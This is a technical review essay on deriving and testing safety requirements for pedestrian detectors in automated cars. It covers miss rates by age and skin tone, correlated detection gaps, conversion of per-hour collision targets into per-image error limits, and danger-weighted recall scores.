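The five lists have 252 rows in total, which a well-equipped laboratory might be able to test. But no row combines heavy scratches with low light, because they are in different lists, even though glare from a scratched lens is worst at night. Combining one row from each list in every possible way would give about 81 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

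Two of their definitions are open to objection. They define light scratches as those the detector can tolerate and heavy scratches as those that impair detection, so by definition no detector can work well with a heavily scratched lens. Defining the categories by physical limits, such as the area and depth of the scratches, would avoid this. The researchers also exclude faults that only lower the image rate or cause the camera to drop images, because these don't change what an image shows. But for a braking system, a dropped image has the same effect as missing everyone in it.

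Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a framework but did not test a detector, so they don't report how much wear raises the miss rate. Engineers who adopt the framework still have to measure this, for example by photographing the same scenes through a new lens and a worn one.

### Human eyesight as the limit

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set how much frost, blur or noise a detector should tolerate. Under its requirements, a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the detector's either.

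They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. They used VIF, a measure of how much of an image's visual information survives, and defined visual change as:

Δv = 1 − VIF

The value is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable. The researchers then asked about 2,000 people online to judge whether photographs showed a car. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. They tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, and collected five answers for every image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

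For each kind of change, the group looked for the value of Δv at which people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. They did this twice, once for correct answers and once for unchanged answers, and found these limits:

| Change | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
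| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The running text of the paper has slightly different limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.)

The accuracy requirement is that, up to the first limit, the software must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. The consistency requirement is that, up to the second limit, its answers must stay the same at least as often as they do when the changes are barely noticeable. Consistency is easier to check because it needs no labelled images. But a detector that misses a woman in both the clear image and the frosty one is still consistent, so for safety this requirement can only supplement the accuracy requirement.

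Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This is partly because the test passes a classifier only if the estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard error is zero or less. For the classifier ResNet50, noise lowered accuracy by 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61, which gives 1.45. A classifier with a true drop of zero would fail about 95% of the time. A usable requirement would have to allow a small margin above zero, such as one percentage point.

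The human limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With few participants, only a large drop in their performance is statistically significant, so the limit is set too high. The software then has to cope with changes that already impair people's judgement. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a drop matters and to recruit enough people to detect it.

The thresholds in the table are for recognising cars and do not apply to pedestrians. Hu and colleagues state that each new task and type of image needs its own experiment. On a second collection with much smaller images, the limit for correct answers under frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The same method would work for pedestrians, with people judging street scenes and marking where somebody is standing.

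A more basic objection is that human eyesight may be too low a standard, so matching it is more convincing as a minimum than as the whole requirement. Most pedestrian deaths in the United States occur in the dark, when drivers see badly. If engineers excluded every image in which people miss the pedestrian, they would remove some of the cases where the system could help most.

Adversarial patches are printed patterns designed to make a detector fail, so they pose a different problem from accidental changes. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested such patches against detectors of the kind used in roadside cameras and found that they lowered detection confidence in sun, rain, fog and darkness, with the strongest effect in poor visibility. The camera looked down at people from 8 to 12 metres away, so the results do not show how often a patch would work against a moving car, which detects people at many distances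 and may also have radar. A requirement against patches has to state their size, position and the distances at which the detector must resist them, and a test of it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of.

### Children and adults

The standards mention differences between people. According to Gu and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 refers to size, age and pose in training and test data, and ISO 21448 gives the example of software that ignores a skateboarder because the skateboarder moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

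The most detailed comparison of age groups comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, which the group revised substantially in 2024. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 real street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled people as adults or children, and a third person settled disagreements. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. A detection counted if its IoU was above 0.5. The revised version gives these miss rates:

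| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The difference was also significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an older study by Brandao, which found that detectors from before the neural-network era also missed children more often.

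CSP has the smallest difference between groups in the table, but it misses the most children. Under a requirement that limited only this difference, CSP would score better than Cascade R-CNN, which misses about half as many children. Limiting the miss rate of each group would fix this problem, which the relative corruption score also has.

Size is the most likely explanation for the gap. Children appear smaller in the images, and the people the detectors missed were also mostly small. Li and colleagues show that the two patterns match, but they did not compare children and adults of equal height in pixels, which would show whether the detectors have trouble with children's proportions and movements or just with small figures. If size is the cause, a camera with more pixels may help more than extra images of children.

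To judge safety, engineers also need to compare how well children and adults are detected at the same distance in metres. A child 30 metres away is in as much danger as an adult at the same spot, so a detector should find both, even though the child's image is smaller. But if the children in these data sets happened to stand farther from the road than the adults, the figures would exaggerate the difference in danger.

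Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between 19,524 adults and 591 children had distorted the result. They removed up to 80% of the adults at random and the gap remained, so the number of adults was not responsible for it. The same 591 children stayed in every version of the test, so it does not show whether they are typical of children near roads.

The average difference in miss rates between men and women was 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. There was practically no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The night images come mostly from one data set, so clothing or places particular to it may have contributed.

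*Beyond Overall Accuracy* applies the same comparison to posture and to hidden body parts, at several confidence thresholds instead of one. Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the upper body or head. This is a problem on streets with parked cars, which tend to hide people's legs. In this paper, Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences.

### Skin tone

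The evidence on skin tone is weaker, and its best-known result did not hold up after revision. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of how skin reacts to sunlight. They used only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators could not reliably judge skin tone on smaller ones. The main test included 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

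Across eight detectors trained on COCO, the average AP was:

| IoU limit | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |

With the usual limit of 0.5, there is hardly any difference. The gap of 11 percentage points appears only when the box has to fit closely. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around the darker-skinned people. That could matter for estimating someone's position, though much less than overlooking them would.

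Wilson and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gap. It remained when they removed partly hidden people, at 74.6% for lighter-skinned people against 62.1% for darker-skinned people. It also remained when they used only daytime images. The night images showed the reverse, but they contained only 15 darker-skinned people. Weighting errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily in training raised the AP for that group from 53.5% to 58.3%. The AP for lighter-skinned people also rose, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

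Labelling rules may also explain some of the gap. The box around a person often includes an umbrella or a suitcase in BDD100K, but usually not in COCO. In those cases, a detector trained on COCO would draw a box that is too small by BDD100K's rules. If people in one group carried more, this alone would produce a gap at the stricter limit. One network had a gap of 9.5 points when trained on COCO and 6.3 when trained on BDD100K, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

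The sample was also small. The researchers estimated that their AP for darker-skinned people was accurate only to within 17 percentage points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They found the same tendency in all eight detectors and in the larger training set, and took this as a sign that it was not pure chance. But the eight detectors were tested on the same people, so a chance feature of that sample could have affected all their results.

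In 2023, the first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.5 percentage points on average. Newspapers covered the finding, and the OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) recorded it as an AI incident, while noting that the software tested was not exactly what companies use. In the revised version, the eight detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, and the difference was not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, which appeared before the revision, cites the original finding.

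The revised result agrees with the small difference that Wilson and colleagues found at an IoU limit of 0.5, but it isn't an independent replication, because Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels from the 2019 study. The two studies give no good reason to believe that research detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. They leave open whether the detectors' boxes fit darker-skinned people less well, and neither study covers people who are small in the image, who account for most misses.

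### How many people a slice needs

Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of the adults and 26.1% of the children in the age comparison, but its overall miss rate was only 5.9% because children made up just 2.9% of the people. It would therefore meet an overall limit of 6% while missing more than one child in four. Applying the limit to each slice of the data would fix this, but a slice is smaller than the whole data set, so its result is less certain.

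The same study shows how a small subgroup can mislead. In dry weather, all eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. In rain, the difference was no longer significant for three of them, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias. But the miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which points to a sample of only 20 children. CSP's gap barely changed, from 17.3 percentage points in dry weather to 16.2 in rain, but it stopped being significant because 20 children are too few to confirm it. CSP missed 13 of the 20, or 65%, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

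To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 3% of a group, testers need at least 99 people from that group, and with only 99 the detector can't miss any. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test only 37% of the time, so a fair test needs several hundred people. They also have to be different people in different places, because a hundred successive images of the same child are closer to one case than to a hundred.

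The need for data grows quickly when testers combine properties. Two age groups, day and night, three kinds of weather and three degrees of occlusion make 36 slices, 18 of them for children. If the 591 children were spread evenly, each of those 18 slices would have about 33. If testers compared all 36 slices with the overall result at the usual 5% level, they could expect about two apparent differences by chance. Engineers therefore have to choose the most important slices, such as children at night, before they see the results, and collect enough images for those.

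## Can a safety target for the car be converted into an error rate for the detector?

Nobody has linked the crossing study's limit of one missed image in five, or SMIRK's limit of 7%, to a number of collisions that society would accept. To make that link, engineers must start with a permitted number of failures per hour for the whole car and work down to a single image. The arithmetic is short, but the answer can change by a factor of more than four million depending on whether they assume that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next more likely.

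### From failures per hour to misses per image

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

collisions per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability that the detector misses the person for too long × probability that such a gap leads to a collision

Suppose a self-driving car may cause at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour by missing pedestrians, or one in 100 million hours. A dangerous encounter is one in which the car will hit somebody unless it brakes. If this happens once every ten hours, the car may fail in at most one of every ten million encounters. (For an emergency-braking system, only encounters in which the driver doesn't brake either would count.)

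Engineers then work out how long the detector can miss a pedestrian before the car can no longer stop in time. If a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the camera takes 20 images before it is too late to stop. To be cautious, we can assume that 20 misses in a row always lead to a collision, which sets the last factor to 1.

The remaining step leads from 20 misses in a row to the miss rate for a single image. Let p be the share of images in which the detector misses a person, and r the probability that another miss follows a miss. The probability of missing the woman in all 20 images is then p × r¹⁹. To keep it below one in ten million, the detector needs the following miss rate:

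| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| The same as for any other image (independent misses) | 45% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 0.0007% |
| 100% | 0.00001% |

All four rows meet the same safety target. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector could miss almost half of the pedestrians in each image and still meet the target. With twice the frame rate, it could miss 67%. An engineer can therefore learn little about safety from the miss rate per image without also measuring how long the detector keeps missing the same pedestrian.

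Simulations also suggest that the length of the gaps in detection matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. The share of drives without a collision rose as the car detected the vehicle in more images, but levelled off once it did so in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect.

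A gap in detection can also delay braking by longer than the gap lasts. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway drives in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception. When it vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the drives ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the control software treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. An engineer who counts only the missed images would set the permitted gap too long for such a car.

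### A template for the missing steps

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, criticised published safety cases for leaving out this conversion. One template they cite includes sample claims that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. It includes no argument for how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. The group, from the University of Waterloo and the parts supplier DENSO, proposed its own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

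Developers list the scenarios in which perception errors could cause a crash and identify the pattern of errors that would cause it in each. For every scenario, they set upper limits on how often it occurs, how likely the error pattern is, and how likely a crash is after that pattern. Multiplying the three limits gives the scenario's share of the risk. Developers can also split the error probability by conditions that affect perception, such as lighting or crowding, because a detector may fail much more often in some of them.

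The template reserves part of the risk for scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this part from an official American list of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The estimate assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, but a detector may well fail in situations that people handle easily.

In the worked example, an automated car approaches a stopped car while driving at up to 40 km/h through a small German city in clear summer daylight. A neural network processes ten laser scans per second to detect other vehicles.

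| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | One every 500 metres, or 80 per hour | Assumes a stopped car at every junction |
| Misses needed for a crash | 14 in an approach of 55 scans | The tracker forgets a vehicle after 9 misses in a row, and braking must then pause for 5 more scans |
| Miss rate in ordinary scenes | 5.2%, with an upper limit of 6.7% | 1,479 scans |
| Miss rate in crowded scenes | 4.5%, with an upper limit of 11.0% | 67 scans |
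| Probability of at least 14 misses | About 1 in 10,000 encounters | Binomial formula |

The binomial formula adds up the probabilities of every number of misses from 14 to 55:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

Here p is the upper limit on the miss rate and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of 55. The final result is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per scan. At 36,000 scans per hour, that is at most about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. Salay and colleagues set no target for their example, but this limit on the crash rate is about 800,000 times 10⁻⁸ per hour.

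Much of that figure reflects a lack of data. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk, although the network missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. Only 67 of the scans were crowded, so the upper limit was far above the measured rate. If the group had tested as many crowded scans as ordinary ones and found the same 4.5%, the calculated risk would have been about nine times lower.

The formula also treats the misses as independent. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars, but say that if the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later scan too. Suppose the network fails to detect one stopped car in 1,000 in every scan. The average miss rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of a crash would be at least 1 in 1,000 encounters, ten times the calculated limit.

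Applying the example to pedestrians would require a new count of permitted misses. The tracker can follow an object through 9 misses only if it already has a record of that object, and it has none of a person stepping out from behind a van. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same 9 and 5 misses for a camera-based detector approaching a stopped car. These numbers hold only for a car with the same tracker, speed, brakes and frame rate as the original.

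The template does make updates easier. When developers retrain the network, they have to measure the miss rates again, but they can keep the list of scenarios and the calculation that connects them to the crash rate.

### What a test result has to prove

Even a correctly derived error rate applies to the road, whereas engineers measure it on a test set. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, wrote the step from one to the other as a formula in 2019. Slightly simplified, it is:

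E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G) > required performance

E(s) is the result on the test images s, such as the share of tests passed. ρ(G) is the probability that the detector meets its safety guarantee anywhere in the stated domain. Developers have to justify the arrow, which is the inference from the test result to that probability. They have to show that the test images represent the domain and could reveal the relevant faults, that the measured score correlates with the required performance, and that the result also holds for causes of failure nobody has identified.

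Burton and colleagues marked six places in a safety case that need such a supporting argument. One is the claim that the detector's limits are strict enough for the whole car, which requires converting a safety target into an error rate. They left that conversion to the safety work on the car, and their pedestrian example uses placeholders instead of numerical limits, such as "FN%" for the permitted misses.

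Researchers trained a small network on CityPersons, identified internal filters that reacted to the lower half of the body, and covered that half of each detected pedestrian in 383 test images. One filter was active in 84.6% of cases before the lower half was covered and in 5.0% afterwards. The network had therefore learned to use particular body parts, a weakness that an overall miss rate for partly hidden people would not reveal.

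The group reported no miss rates before and after covering people's legs, so the experiment does not show that the network missed people whose legs were hidden. In their sample picture, the network still found a woman whose lower half they had covered. The miss rates in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* are a better reason to test such cases separately.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the new standard to the stop-sign detector from the York researchers' work. It again starts with a target for missed signs per 1,000 miles and derives the requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of images. The conversion uses the number of detections the car needs per sign, which depends on the camera's frame rate and the decision software.

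Hawkins describes these steps but gives none of the figures that lead to the 95%, so readers cannot recalculate it. Those figures matter because, as with the five people at the crossing, the same 95% can come from a detector that briefly misses every sign or from one that misses one sign in 20 completely.

Hawkins then combines the requirements for missed signs, false signs and position into a single requirement, an average precision (AP) of at least 0.90. He says that developers must justify this threshold against all three. Meeting it does not guarantee the required 95% recall, though. A detector that never finds 8% of the signs, and makes no other mistakes, has an AP of 0.92, so it meets the combined requirement with a recall of only 92%.

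### How companies set their figures

Companies rarely publish such calculations. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* between December 2021 and April 2022, recruiting mainly through the Swedish car industry. Seventeen of the practitioners talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

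One interviewee described the method much as the safety literature does. The team starts with a goal such as at most one collision in a billion hours, sketches the system's functions, and divides the goal among them in smaller and smaller pieces. Another said this would not work for an automated car, because nobody could capture its behaviour in requirements. A third asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision was only 50%. The interviewees could not give their actual targets because of confidentiality.

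Dividing the permitted error among components became harder closer to the data. One practitioner could work out roughly how accurate the perception had to be, but not how precisely people had to draw the boxes in the training images. Another warned that a small error in the data or in a sensor's calibration can make the whole system fail, not just perform slightly worse. If so, developers can't simply give each component a proportional share of the permitted error.

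Some companies relied on redundancy to get achievable figures. An interviewee said that several sensors and algorithms look for the same pedestrian, so it's "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". The chance that they all miss depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

The interviews are more than four years old, and practice may have changed. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the literature and still found little published work that systematically derives requirements for learned components and keeps them traceable to the safety of the whole system.

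### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to a recall of 0.910

The York lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues has the most complete chain from a safety target for the car to an error rate for the detector, although it concerns lane markings instead of pedestrians. In the study, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a motorway lane 3.7 metres wide. A camera and a neural network find the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

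| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Leaves the safe part of the road with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolates from earlier lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| Network | Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
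| Network | Mean squared error of the lane positions below 0.66 metres |

The study equates 0.94 seconds with 94 images, so the camera takes 100 images per second. At that rate, 143 images take 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

To find the required accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues limited the probability that errors persist through 143 images to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assumed that errors become more likely as a run continues, with a growth factor of 1.05, and calculated that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images. That is an accuracy of 0.973. One can reproduce their figure by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the one before:

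P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With P = 0.027, however, the "probability" of an error exceeds 1 at the 76th image and 27 at the last. If it is capped at 1, the same model permits an initial error rate of 24%. If errors were independent, the permitted rate would be 86%. The published 2.7% is therefore stricter than the group's assumption requires, but only because of a mathematical mistake. The growth factor is also assumed rather than measured.

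Another problem is that the calculation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single window of 143 images, while an hour contains about 2,500 such windows. If each window had that probability of failure, the failure rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the limit for the perception system.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then lowered the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which raises the permitted errors from 2.7% to 11.1% of images. They say they balanced the calculated value against safeguards elsewhere in the system and against test results, but they show no calculation. The safeguards may well justify the change, since the tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, but a safety case would have to show how much each safeguard contributes. Adjusting a limit to test results also risks basing it on what the network can do instead of what the car needs.

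The study derives recall and precision from two limits: at most 2.7% of images may contain errors, and at most 79.8% may have no detection. The second limit comes from solving P⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for P, which treats the images as independent. For the first limit, the study instead assumes that error probabilities grow.

The resulting limits for recall and precision do not keep errors below 2.7% on an ordinary motorway either. If 90% of images contain lane markings, a network that just meets these limits is wrong in about 8.5% of all images. Its error rate would stay below 2.7% only if fewer than about 29% of images contained markings. The limits therefore fit the relaxed accuracy of 0.889, which has no published derivation.

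For position accuracy, the perception system's requirement limits how long a large error may last, whereas the network's requirement limits the mean squared error. The network's limit is given as "0.66 metres", but a mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, a constant error of 0.8 metres passes, because its square is 0.64. A 20-second recording in which the position is wrong by 2 metres for 1.5 seconds and perfect the rest of the time also passes, with a mean squared error of 0.30. Both would violate the perception system's requirement.

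Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude systematic failures, which occur every time a certain input appears, from the calculation. They say developers must eliminate these failures because no probability can account for them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and developers must repeat the safety process. Under that rule, SMIRK's developers would have had to repeat the process because the system frequently rejected one construction worker, rather than averaging those errors with its other results.

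### Why misses come in runs

SMIRK's test results show how far real misses can be from independent ones. For independent misses with rate p, the probability of two or more in a window of five images is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

If misses are independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate, the highest SMIRK's requirements allow within 50 metres, would miss a pedestrian more than once in 4.2% of five-image windows. The requirements allow this in only 1% of windows, so the detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3% or less.

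The detector that Borg and colleagues tested did much better than that, missing about 0.14% of people within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of windows would have contained two or more misses, but 0.13% did, nearly seventy times as many. With the anomaly detector added, the miss rate was 2.0%, and 2.3% of windows contained two or more misses, compared with the 0.38% expected if misses were independent.

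We should expect a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image to miss her in the next, because successive images are so similar. At 50 km/h and ten images per second, the car moves 1.4 metres between images, and a person 40 metres away appears less than 4% taller. Her coat, the wall behind her and the parked car hiding her legs are the same. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector's errors repeat when its input hardly changes. They give the example of a distant black car that a laser-based detector lost for three scans, probably because the dark surface absorbed much of the light. Misses are closer to independent when their cause changes quickly, as random sensor noise does.

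A limit on five-image windows detects some of this clustering, but it doesn't limit the longest gap in detection. With overlapping windows, ten separate runs of three misses produce 50 windows with two or more misses, and so does a single run of 48 misses. At SMIRK's ten images per second, the short runs last 0.3 seconds each and the long one lasts 4.8 seconds. Engineers who want to prevent collisions would do better to limit how often a gap lasts too long for the car to avoid one.

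### What a tracker and a second sensor can repair

A tracker can keep following a pedestrian through a short gap in detections by predicting where she is. Motro and Ghosh found that the usual assumption of independent misses makes trackers drop objects too early. In their example, a tracker gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, then receives three scans without a detection. Assuming independent misses at a rate of 5% lowers the probability to 11%. Allowing for misses that persist lowers it only to 87.5%, and makes the tracker more likely to recognise the car when the detector finds it again. In tests on recordings of vehicles, this change improved tracking with all three detectors.

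For pedestrians, the prediction becomes unreliable sooner, because a person can stop or turn within a step. A tracker that keeps objects for longer also keeps false detections for longer, which can contribute to ghost braking. It also cannot track a person the detector has never found.

A second sensor can help in that case, provided either sensor can trigger braking. SMIRK brakes only if the radar and the camera agree. If either were enough, it would miss only the people whom both sensors failed to detect, but a false alarm from either one would trigger braking.

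How much a second sensor helps depends on how often both sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera detects one pedestrian in 1,000 too late, and so does a radar. If the failures are independent, both will detect the same person too late once in a million encounters. If the radar also fails for one in ten of the people the camera detects too late, both will fail once in 10,000 encounters. Darkness affects a camera far more than a radar, but a parked van can hide a child from both.

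Software can also check for signs that the detector is missing something. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) checks a car's perception with several tests, but needs data from a redundant sensor to find missed objects and false detections. *TRIM* (2026) tries to do without the redundant sensor by monitoring activity inside a laser-based detector. On the nuScenes data set, a monitor that used several successive scans was better than one that used a single scan at recognising when the detector was missing objects. *TRIM* describes the study as preliminary and does not regard the monitor as sufficient to ensure safety by itself.

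### Three hundred million hours

Engineers could avoid the conversion by driving the finished car until they had shown directly that it met the target. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of driving T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives:

T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the car must drive 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. One failure would raise the required driving to about 474 million hours. Even a car twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of completing the 300 million hours without a failure. The drives would also have to represent the whole operational design domain (ODD), and a major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

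Testing the detector alone takes far less data. A tester needs only 32 independent images in which the detector misses nobody to show with the same confidence that recall is above 0.910. The difference between 32 images and 300 million hours has to come from the assumptions that connect them, especially those about how misses follow one another.

Testing whole encounters lies between these extremes. In the example with one dangerous encounter every ten hours, the car is allowed to fail once in ten million encounters, so the test needs 30 million encounters without a failure. Simulation can produce that many, but the results count as evidence only if the simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones.

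Dividing the target between two sensors does not by itself reduce the testing needed. The camera could be allowed to fail once in 10,000 encounters, and the radar once in 1,000 of the cases where the camera has failed. Showing that the camera meets its target takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. Showing the same for the radar takes 3,000 encounters in which the camera failed and the radar did not. If the camera fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting those 3,000 cases would take 30 million encounters. The engineers can shorten this by searching recorded drives for people the camera misses and testing the radar on those, but the result then covers only the kinds of failure they knew how to look for.

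## Can a score count the dangerous misses more than the harmless ones?

A car drives at 50 km/h along a street with ten pedestrians. One detector misses a man standing on the pavement, 60 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. Another detector finds him but misses a woman who steps into the car's path 15 metres ahead. Each detector finds nine of the ten pedestrians, so both have a recall of 90%. The man is in no danger, and the first detector has several seconds to find him in later images. The woman is in immediate danger because the car needs 12 metres to stop. The second detector has to find her within the next 3 metres, or about two images at ten per second, for the car to stop in time.

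To reflect this difference, a tester can give every person a weight:

weighted recall = Σ weights of the people found ÷ Σ weights of all people

If the woman has a weight of 1 and the other nine people have weights of 0.1 each, the first detector scores 95% and the second 47%. These weights are invented. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate weights from the traffic situation, and the choice of method can change which detector scores higher.

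### Distance and time

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts existing measures of danger by whether they use time, distance or reachability. The most common is time to collision (TTC), which is 1.1 seconds for the woman. A related measure, time-to-brake, is the time left before the car must start braking, which is about 0.2 seconds in her case.

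Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, combine distance and time in what they call object criticality. They calculate three weights with the same formula:

κ = max(0, 1 − (x ÷ x_max)²)

For κ_d, x is the object's current distance from the car. For κ_r, it is the distance at which the object will pass the car if both keep their speed and direction, and for κ_t it is the time until then. The tester chooses the three limits x_max. The combined weight is:

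κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

The combined weight is close to 1 whenever any one of its three components is. One of the paper's settings uses limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which give the woman a weight of 1.00 and the man 0.99. His distance contributes nothing, but the car will pass within 3 metres of him, so κ_r is 0.98. Limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds reduce his weight to 0.64. Anybody on an ordinary pavement is close to the car's path, so the model separates pedestrians in danger from the rest only if the limits are tight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested the model only on cars.

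They also define weighted recall a little differently, calculating the weights in the numerator from the position and speed that the detector reports and those in the denominator from the true values. Suppose two cars each have a true weight of 0.5. The detector misses one and reports the other as much closer than it is, which gives it a weight of 1. The weighted recall is then 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 100%, although the detector found only one car. They define a matching weighted precision to account for false positives, weighting each by how dangerous the object would be if it existed.

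Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculated an average precision (AP) from these two measures for nine detectors on nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, the ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 of the combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. Very small gaps can lie behind these changes. For example, REG1.6 scores higher than SSNREG on ordinary AP (0.722 against 0.717) but lower on weighted AP (0.7895 against 0.7903). Ceccarelli and Montecchi say developers should choose the limits to suit the application, and that their analysis is not meant to prove any detector safe. Developers who choose the limits after testing can pick ones that rank their own detector first.

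### Where car and pedestrian could meet

Because the TTC assumes constant velocity, it is infinite for a boy standing still at the kerb, 2 metres from the car's path. But if he can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, he can reach the path in 2 seconds. A car 40 metres away at 50 km/h arrives after 2.9 seconds, so it could hit him.

Reachability analysis takes this into account. It calculates the reachable set R(τ), which contains every place somebody could be after τ seconds, and looks for the first moment when the sets of the car and the pedestrian overlap:

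TTC_RSB = min { τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_pedestrian(τ) ≠ ∅ }

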